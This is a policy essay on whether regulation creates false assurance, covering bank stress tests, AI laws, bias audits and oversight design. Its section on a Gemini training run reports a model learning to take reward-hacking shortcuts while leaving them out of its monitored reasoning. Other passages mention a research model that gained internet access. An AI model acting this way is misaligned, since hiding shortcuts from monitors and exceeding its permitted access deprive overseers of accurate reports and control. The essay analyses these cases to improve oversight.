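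Two of his predictions concern vigilance directly. The first is that a more predictable test would lead banks to hold less capital above the required amount. They keep this cushion partly because they don't know what next year's test will demand. For example, a hypothetical bank that needs 10% capital this year but might need 11% next year holds 11%. If a more predictable test halves the possible rise, the bank can hold 10.5%. The requirement hasn't changed, and the Fed's estimate would be correct, but the bank has less capital to absorb losses in a real recession. The bank held the extra capital to guard against a higher requirement, not a recession, so reducing it isn't careless. Bowman could fairly reply that an unpredictable test is an odd way to make banks safer.

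Barr also predicts that banks would invest less in their own risk management and concentrate on the Fed's models. This crowding out would be damaging because a bank's own model is useful largely when it disagrees with the Fed's. Suppose the Fed's model detects half of the dangerous exposures, the bank's own model detects 60%, and they miss exposures independently. Together they detect 80%. If the bank replaces its model with a copy of the Fed's, they detect only 50%, and the same is true at every other bank that does this. Barr calls this a "model monoculture". He adds that banks might all buy the assets that the model treats favorably, which would create a new danger for the whole financial system.

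These are predictions by an opponent of the proposal, and he doesn't estimate how large the effects would be. He points out that the Fed doesn't either, although it acknowledges in the proposal that gaming would increase. The history of OFHEO's test lends some support to his warning about stagnation, but the comparison is limited because the Fed doesn't depend on Congress for its annual budget and writes a new scenario every year. According to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), the 2026 scenario had unemployment reaching 10% and house prices falling by about 30%, nearly three times the fall that OFHEO assumed.

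#### What the Fed decided in 2026

In February the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep banks' existing stress-test requirements until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented again and said this was the stagnation he had predicted. The decision meant that the 2026 test had no effect on how much capital banks needed, though a one-year delay to consider comments is very different from never refitting the model, as happened at OFHEO.

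*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in the results released in June, the banks' total capital fell less in the hypothetical recession than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. The banks then paid shareholders a record amount in dividends and share buybacks, exceeding the previous high set in 2019, according to the Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍). This could be a sign of false assurance, but banks also pay out more when profits are high and when they hold more capital than they need, and the size of the payments doesn't show which explanation is right.

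Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board approved the reforms on September 30 by six votes to one, with Barr dissenting. The Fed will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. Starting in 2028, it will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, again without materially changing their overall level. Two banking associations welcomed the decision.

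Some critics would prefer to stop using the tests to set capital requirements. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr proposed separating the two. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants supervisors to use the tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less by gaming the test, and the Fed could change it more freely. But supervisors would have to persuade or order each bank to fix the weaknesses they found, whereas a capital requirement applies automatically.

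The Fed released the details of its models with the proposal in October 2025, almost a year before the final vote, and as Barr pointed out at the time, it can't take them back. Banks regularly report how much capital they hold, so economists should be able to see whether the voluntary cushion shrinks as the tests become more predictable. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether a bank's staff have stopped looking for risks that the Fed's models miss.

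## AI rules in force and how companies, reviewers and the public respond

The Federal Reserve has run stress tests for 17 years. Laws written for AI are much newer, and some of their main requirements haven't taken effect. As of December 2026, the laws covering the most powerful models mostly require developers to publish their safety practices and follow them, and seldom require a particular oversight method.

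### What the laws require

The clearest legal requirement for human review is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, grade students or help decide who gets a loan. The company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were to take effect on August 2, 2026. In May the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

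Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors the person must catch, so it's unclear whether a reviewer who caught only one in five would count as effective. Suppliers must help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, though a similar warning did little in the experiments on picture sorting. For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera to a database, the article requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police.

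The Act has different rules for developers of general-purpose models. If a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act specifies the kind of test but not the details, many of which are in a voluntary code of practice that Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign the code agree to write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model and, with some exceptions, let independent outsiders evaluate the model.

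California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law lets developers choose which tests to run. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

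New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Method named |
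|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | starts in December 2027 for most systems | human review, with no required catch rate |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | in force | evaluation and attempts to cause misbehaviour, details open |
| EU code of practice | in force, voluntary | outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | in force | none |
| New York RAISE Act | starts in January 2027 | none |

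A law like SB 53 avoids locking in a bad method, but it gives developers a reason to promise less. If a developer runs eight tests before each release and lists all eight in its framework, skipping one becomes a violation. Listing only three would let it skip the other five when a deadline is close. The law partly counters this by requiring developers to publish and explain any important change to the framework.

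In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. The law probably did not cause this, because Anthropic mainly blamed competition from developers that had made no such promise.

Publishing documents also lets outsiders find gaps they could not otherwise see. In November, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's public safety roadmap contained no goal for alignment, which means making models behave as intended. The roadmap is supposed to cover some of the company's highest-priority goals.

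### Certification in return for legal protection

None of these laws gives developers a compliance defence. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed one. The state's attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and each body would write its own plan for judging whether a model was safe enough. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. Supporters have since promoted the idea in other states, usually calling the private bodies independent verification organisations.

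A private body can change its tests in weeks, while a legislature may need years. The bill also let the attorney general withdraw a body's licence if new technology had made its methods obsolete. A similar power might have helped with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose regulator never refitted its model.

Developers would choose and pay the licensed body that certifies them, which weakens the scheme. If one body rejected 30% of models and another 5%, most developers would presumably go to the second, as factories in Gujarat kept the environmental auditors who gave them good results. The legal defence would make a lenient certificate even more valuable, because it would protect the developer from lawsuits that might otherwise expose the leniency. The attorney general could revoke a lenient body's licence, but would first have to detect the leniency, and nobody has a reliable test for dangerous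 capabilities against which to check the body's results.

### New York City's bias audits

The fullest record of how companies respond to an AI rule comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to select job applicants must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects from each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate in that category. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

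Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, since a rejected applicant could use the published figures in a discrimination lawsuit.

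New York's state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, operators misdirected three quarters of the calls. The shortage of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

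This is hard to describe as a loss of vigilance, because the city hadn't inspected hiring tools before the law. The main lesson is that a rule can have very little effect of any kind if companies decide whether it covers them and nobody checks their decision.

The 18 published audits could still have given some applicants false assurance. For example, the audits don't cover age or disability, so a 60-year-old who sees that a tool has been audited for bias might wrongly conclude that someone has checked how it treats older people. Wright and colleagues didn't study what applicants believed.

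### Green's argument against required human review

New York's rule did little because so few employers published audits. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone complies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 such policies from around the world. The policies rely on officials to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it, but Green reviews evidence that people mostly can't do this reliably. He concludes that the policies make it acceptable for governments to use algorithms that would otherwise seem too flawed, and shift the blame for mistakes from the agencies and vendors who chose the algorithm to the official who uses it.

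In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial algorithm's estimate of whether a defendant would commit another crime, although the company kept its method secret. The court relied partly on judges being free to disagree with the score. If judges rarely recognise a bad score, that freedom protects defendants much less than the court assumed.

Some flaws also don't show up when people review one case at a time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra care, using the cost of their care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias. A nurse who reviewed each score would have seen nothing wrong with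 a low score for a patient with low costs.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case before adoption.

One reply is that catching errors is only part of the reviewer's job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list other reasons to involve a person, such as explaining a decision to whoever it affects, taking responsibility for it, or slowing the process down. A person who is refused a benefit may reasonably want to speak to a human official even if the official is no better than the algorithm at spotting mistakes. These are fair reasons to involve a person, but they don't justify a policy whose stated purpose is to prevent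 errors.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes building distrust of them into the rules. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and sometimes decide as a group. Like Green, Laux wants someone to check the overseers, but he is more hopeful that good institutions can make human oversight work.

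The strength of Green's argument depends on what governments would do without the oversight policy. Suppose ten agencies adopt an algorithm that makes 100 harmful errors a year at each agency, and human reviewers catch 30 of every 100. The public suffers 700 errors a year. If eight of the agencies would have used the algorithm anyway, there would have been 800 errors without the policy, so even this weak review is worth having. If only five would have, the policy has raised the number from 500 to 700. The policy breaks even at seven agencies. (This ignores the errors officials make without an algorithm, which would make the policy look better.) Green doesn't estimate how many agencies adopt an algorithm only because a person will oversee it, and this would be hard to find out because few officials would admit to it.

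### Whether regulation makes people trust AI more

People say regulation would reassure them. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people in the UK said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, and about four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as reliability monitoring.

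Neither survey can establish that people would become less careful, because respondents in both were predicting their own feelings about rules in general. A better test would be to tell a random half of a product's users that the law regulates it, then count the mistakes each half missed. The experiments on certification marks are closer to this, although their labels came from certifiers, not the law.

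In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, about two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Only 43% of all participants thought existing laws were adequate, so confidence in regulation can't explain most of this unchecked reliance. As with careful and careless developers, a new rule could do more damage among the remaining third, who said they did check.

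### The penalty that hid Gemini's shortcuts

A rule can also create false assurance without changing how careful anyone is, if the system under review learns to look better on the check. Google published an example in October 2026 when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

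The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. A model asked to write a sorting program, for instance, might write one that recognises the test lists and prints prewritten answers. In many models, such a plan appears in the reasoning before the model carries it out.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, says that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring only the words would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

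The effect is easier to see with a count. If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, a model that began with 100 would have changed like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of shortcuts a reader could find from the reasoning fell by 10%, while the number a reader would miss quadrupled. Counting suspicious words was even more misleading, perhaps because the model wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

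A model that took a shortcut and mentioned it in its reasoning risked the penalty. It could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and the second option kept the reward that the shortcut earned. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so the model shifted towards taking shortcuts without mentioning them. In a comparable run where Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

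Any check can mislead people in this way if they judge safety by the number of faults it finds. That number equals the total number of faults multiplied by the share the check detects, so it falls if there are fewer faults or if the check gets worse at finding them. Google could tell which had happened because it also examined the solutions. A regulator that received only the monitoring results would have recorded a large improvement. A law that fined developers for every shortcut found in a model's reasoning would have given them a reason to train models in the way that hides shortcuts.

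Google used the episode to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released, so it doesn't show how often this happens in products. Other models may differ in how easily they can keep a plan out of their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control its written reasoning, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test for that ability didn't exist yet.

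### Outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Google found this problem itself. Anthropic invited an outside reviewer, the Berkeley nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI, to look for problems in its August 2026 report on the dangers of its own models. One section of the report covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, because very fast progress could leave too little time to make new models safe.

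*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

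The public statement may have been true, but it made an uncertain estimate sound like a limit the company hadn't reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

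METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range of uncertainty at roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so nobody could be confident whether the true figure was above or below 2. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

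This was the second time METR had criticized this part of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the company's February report, objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

An outside reviewer with good access can therefore correct a company's account of itself, but the public still has to trust the reviewer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and reveal that Anthropic had made redactions. METR's terms had been worse in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto that entire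 review, although it didn't remove anything.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to let an outsider do any of this, or to admit everything that Anthropic admitted. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the August report disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. As a result, Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Anyone who relied on the February verdict was relying partly on a safeguard that wasn't running, much as airlines relied on a 737 MAX warning that didn't work. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and a harsh penalty for such admissions might discourage the next company from making them.

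### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has gone beyond the legal minimum in a different way. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that no developer should continue an advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, without structured safety documents, ideally safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

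The Nimrod's safety case failed largely because the people who wrote it already believed the aircraft was safe. OpenAI had a recent reason to doubt that its own systems were safe. On September 20 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it published the September proposal during the pause. People who have just seen a safeguard fail are more likely to look hard for the next failure, though this may fade after a few years without incidents.

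OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. A safety case meant to authorise a training run has to address abilities that may appear only during that run.

Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of documents and audits that nobody has shown to make a system safer, which they call "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They argue that safety depends more on how an organisation treats people who bring bad news, and they recommend having senior safety staff and rewarding stubborn critics. Their criticism applies to a safety case that a company writes only to get approval, but a safety case that makes engineers answer a stubborn critic in writing would follow their advice.

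OpenAI adopted safety cases, which SB 53 doesn't require, nine months after the law took effect. This is some evidence against the idea that a legal minimum stops developers from doing more, but it's only one company, and the September incident probably influenced OpenAI more than any law did.

### The missing measurements before the rules

Researchers can't tell whether a rule made people less careful without knowing how careful they were before it, and almost nobody has measured this for AI. Wright and colleagues counted audits after New York City's law took effect. METR studied one developer and had no comparison with what that developer would have done without a law. Developers' public reports might show a drop in voluntary testing, but a developer can also run the same tests and pay less attention to the results.

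New York's RAISE Act will be of little help in measuring how rules affect the care people take, because most of the developers it covers have been following nearly the same rules in California since January 2026. The postponement of Article 14 offers a better opportunity, because companies can measure how carefully their staff work before its duties begin on December 2, 2027. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications could secretly insert 200 wrong recommendations earlier that year, count how many its staff catch, and correct the rest before they affect a customer. It could repeat the test in 2028 with the same kinds of error. If a bank outside the EU ran the same tests on the same system, comparing the results would help separate the effect of the law from the effect of staff getting used to the AI.

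## Whether to require an AI oversight method that is still unreliable

Legislators are acting without those measurements. From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the provision will fail unless the House agrees by January 5 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, and a White House order giving developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still calls AI auditing an immature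 field.

### The case for requiring it

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. The method catches some faults that people miss. | It may mostly catch faults that people would have found anyway. |
| 2. Without a rule, competition pushes developers to drop it. | Developers keep any method that saves them money. |
| 3. Using the method improves it and trains people to run it. | Methods also improve without a law. |
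| 4. People rarely relax enough to cancel the gain. | A weak method leaves little gain to cancel. |

Campaign groups make this case most directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), along with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others, wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to require independent audits of AI models. They argue that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter doesn't discuss how accurate the audits would be or whether anyone would take less care because of them.

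The first premise holds for code review, since Claude Opus 5 found almost two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had let through. Whether the second holds depends on the method. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo worry about losing the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. A model that doesn't reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost, so each developer might give up readable reasoning for fear of losing to competitors, even if all of them would be better off keeping it.

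OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a possible example. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning could be monitored, and released it anyway. The paper concludes that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring.

AI code review saves engineers time and catches bugs that would annoy customers, so developers have good reason to buy it even if no law requires it. They have less reason to look hard for faults that would delay a launch. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready, and that they end the search for failures early.

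In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) responds to the common objection that safety rules would let foreign rivals win. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards to get ahead won't stay ahead for long. This argument is more persuasive for governments than for companies, because a company can make a lot of money in thirteen months.

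In support of the third premise, Fortune (2026) published the argument that most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it, and that more of it should exist outside them. Groups such as METR already have much of the necessary skill, but they lack a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. Such a system would give insurers a trusted basis for pricing AI risks. But the share of known bugs that the leading code reviewers missed fell from half to about a quarter in five months, without a law requiring anyone to use them. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a loss of quality. Giving developers about a month to hire auditors doesn't help the profession grow that way.

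The fourth premise fits most of the traffic data, in which drivers usually offset only part of the benefit. It is much less safe to assume for a method that catches 5% of what engineers miss, because the gain would disappear if engineers became even slightly less careful.

### The case for holding back

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. People read compliance as safety. | They also read a clean record as safety, with or without a rule. |
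| 2. Nobody knows how many faults the method misses. | Researchers can measure this for some faults, such as software bugs. |
| 3. Care falls with people's belief in the method, not with its performance. | People adjust when they see the method's mistakes. |
| 4. A law fixes the method while AI changes. | A law can expire, or leave the method open. |

An early version of this argument appears in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American think tank AEI. Early motoring laws required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each car. AEI argues that he gave the public a false sense of security, so people didn't learn to deal with fast traffic, and that AI rules might have the same effect. It offers no evidence of how pedestrians behaved. In work from 2025 and 2026, most people who raise these worries want some kind of rule, and they tend to defend only one or two of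 the four premises.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) supports the first premise, warning that people take results from a narrow test as evidence that a system is safe in general. But they can make that mistake without a law. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that each generation of AI released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. If so, people would grow complacent even if the government did not require the oversight method.

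The second premise is strongest for rare and dangerous behaviour. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme against its developer. Outside reviewers objected that the case relied on human reviewers and monitoring programs without evidence of how well either worked in practice (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

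As evidence for the third premise, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people treated an AI's explanations as a general sign of competence, without judging the content of each one. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. But the inspectors of copper parts could see the flaws their colleague had missed, and praise for that colleague didn't mislead them. The premise therefore applies mainly when people can't see what an oversight method misses.

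The fourth premise has support even among people who favour regulation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, says that governments face an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. The report proposes making companies disclose what they do and letting the government verify it. Entrenchment can last a long time. For example, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never re-estimated the model used in their stress test.

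### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better measurements could settle the factual parts of this dispute, such as how many faults a method misses, whether developers would use it without a law, and how much less carefully people work once the law applies.

Measurements can't settle all of the disagreement over whether to require an unreliable oversight method, because people who agree on the effects may weigh them differently. Suppose everyone agrees that a rule would prevent 100 minor failures a year but raise the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.1%, because developers would release powerful systems sooner. Some people would accept that trade, and others would refuse any increase in the risk of a catastrophe.

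People also disagree about whose benefits count. If a developer responds to a required review by releasing its product two months earlier, an economist might count the time saved as a benefit of the rule. But members of the public who face the extra faults from the earlier release never agreed to that trade-off and may get nothing from it.

Who should bear the burden of proof is also a question of values. Ben Green would require a government agency to show that human oversight works before relying on it, while the campaign groups would require developers to meet government standards. When nobody knows a method's miss rate, the side that has to prove its case will probably lose.

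### How much vigilance there is to lose

A rule can't make people stop checking if they don't check now. In the survey of 47 countries, about two thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that fewer than half of organisations monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do.

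In the earlier example, the developer's engineers let 400 faults a year reach customers. If customers notice 10% of these in time, 360 cause harm. A required method stops 120 of the 400, leaving 280. If customers then stop checking altogether, all 280 cause harm, 80 fewer than before. Had customers stayed as careful as they were, the reduction would have been 108, so their reduced checking cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The engineers could cancel all of it by catching 43% of faults instead of 60%.

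These averages understate the importance of a few unusually careful people. When a security researcher or journalist finds a fault, the company may fix it for everyone, so it could do more damage if ten such people stopped checking than if ten thousand users who hardly checked did.

Developers have the most vigilance to lose if an unreliable oversight method is required. Regulators currently have less to lose than the Boeing case might suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The danger there is that lawmakers will see certificates of compliance and decide not to fund inspectors.

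### Design choices

#### Publishing miss rates

People are less likely to rely too much on a method if they know how much it misses. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report the share of harmful behaviour that gets past their monitoring in standard scenarios, every quarter or with each new model. Developers would also have to explain any important difference between the monitoring they tested and the monitoring they use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish some results of this kind, but their tests differ too much for a fair comparison. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also supports publication, but only "as appropriate".

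The Illinois audit won't necessarily show what share of faults a developer's monitoring misses. The auditor has to judge whether the developer complied with the law and assess its internal controls, and a developer could do well on both even if its monitoring missed half of all faults.

The main drawback of publishing a miss rate is that developers may try to improve the figure without fixing the fault. It is also important not to publish the model's reasoning alongside the rate. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that showing users the reasoning could backfire, because developers would feel pressure to train it to look safe. Google's accidental penalty had much the same effect.

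#### Expiry and re-testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks, for instance after the developer updates the model. Expiry also forces the regulator to re-examine the method. Brookings similarly praises California's law because its yearly framework updates and quarterly summaries make oversight continuous.

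Re-testing costs money, and people may come to treat it as a routine. Testing only on fixed dates also works badly when models change quickly. A yearly test result for an AI code reviewer could be badly out of date for months, so it makes sense to test after every major change too.

#### No full compliance defence

If complying with a standard isn't a full defence in court, a developer that meets the standard still has a reason to fix dangers it doesn't cover, but courts will then sometimes punish careful companies. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* describes a compromise from the organisation Fathom. A court would presume that a developer with independent verification had met a heightened standard of care, but a victim could present evidence that it hadn't. This is safer than a full defence, although few victims can afford to investigate an AI developer.

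The proposed SAFE AI Act would combine government standards with liability for unintended actions a developer's models take against other people. *Frontier AI Auditing* would instead protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith. This protection encourages people to look for faults without excusing the company responsible for them.

#### Duties on both makers and adapters

If a law binds only the companies that adapt a general AI model, the model's maker may leave the safety work to them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* includes an example with one maker and three adapters in different fields. A minimum safety standard for the adapters alone made the products in two fields less safe than they were without a rule, and total safety fell. Adding a minimum standard for the maker prevented this and still improved the least safe product. Tsoy's model, in which companies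 bargain later, doesn't predict the same backfire, so the case for binding both the maker and the adapters is good but not conclusive.

AI code review also gives a practical reason to bind both the maker and the adapter. Its performance fell by up to a quarter on one company's private code, so the maker's published miss rate may be too optimistic for a particular adapter. Each adapter would have to test the reviewer on its own code, which is a heavy burden for a small firm.

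#### A second check by the regulator

A regulator that repeats some of the company's checks can spot a lenient company and keep its own staff in practice. The FAA did this when it issued aircraft certificates in alternate weeks with Boeing. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two bills rely on private verifiers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts.

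Private verifiers are easier to find but need supervision. The Gujarat experiment supports assigning them at random and paying them from a central fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. None of these measures helps if all the verifiers use the same inadequate test.

#### An outcome or a disclosure instead of a named method

A law can require a result instead of a specific method. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want AI companies to have a duty of care, a general obligation to act with reasonable caution. Companies could then adopt better methods without waiting for a new law, but someone would still have to judge whether they were careful enough. The American Steamboat Act of 1838 told inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe",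 and standards varied from region to region. In 1852 Congress required a pressure test, which it could do because a usable test existed. Many dangers from AI don't yet have a usable test.

Requiring disclosure is less demanding for the regulator, but it may also achieve less. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the California law provides only "disclosure of intent", when catastrophic risks require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Davies and Bearman propose a middle option in which developers must report specific results but may choose the test. This leaves room for better tests and makes gaming harder, though a developer could still choose an easy test.

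### A rule for AI code review

Suppose a law requires a second AI model to review every AI-written change to the software that runs hospitals, banks and power grids. The regulator secretly plants faults among the ordinary changes to measure how well the review works, and the company removes any that remain before the software goes into use.

| Danger | Provision |
|---|---|
| Customers mistake compliance for safety | The company publishes how many planted faults got through, with examples, and can't advertise its software as certified safe |
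| Engineers stop reading the code | The test counts what engineers and the AI catch together, and compares it with what engineers caught before the law |
| The company chooses an easy test | The regulator writes the faults |
| The result goes out of date | The regulator repeats the test every quarter and whenever the reviewing model changes |
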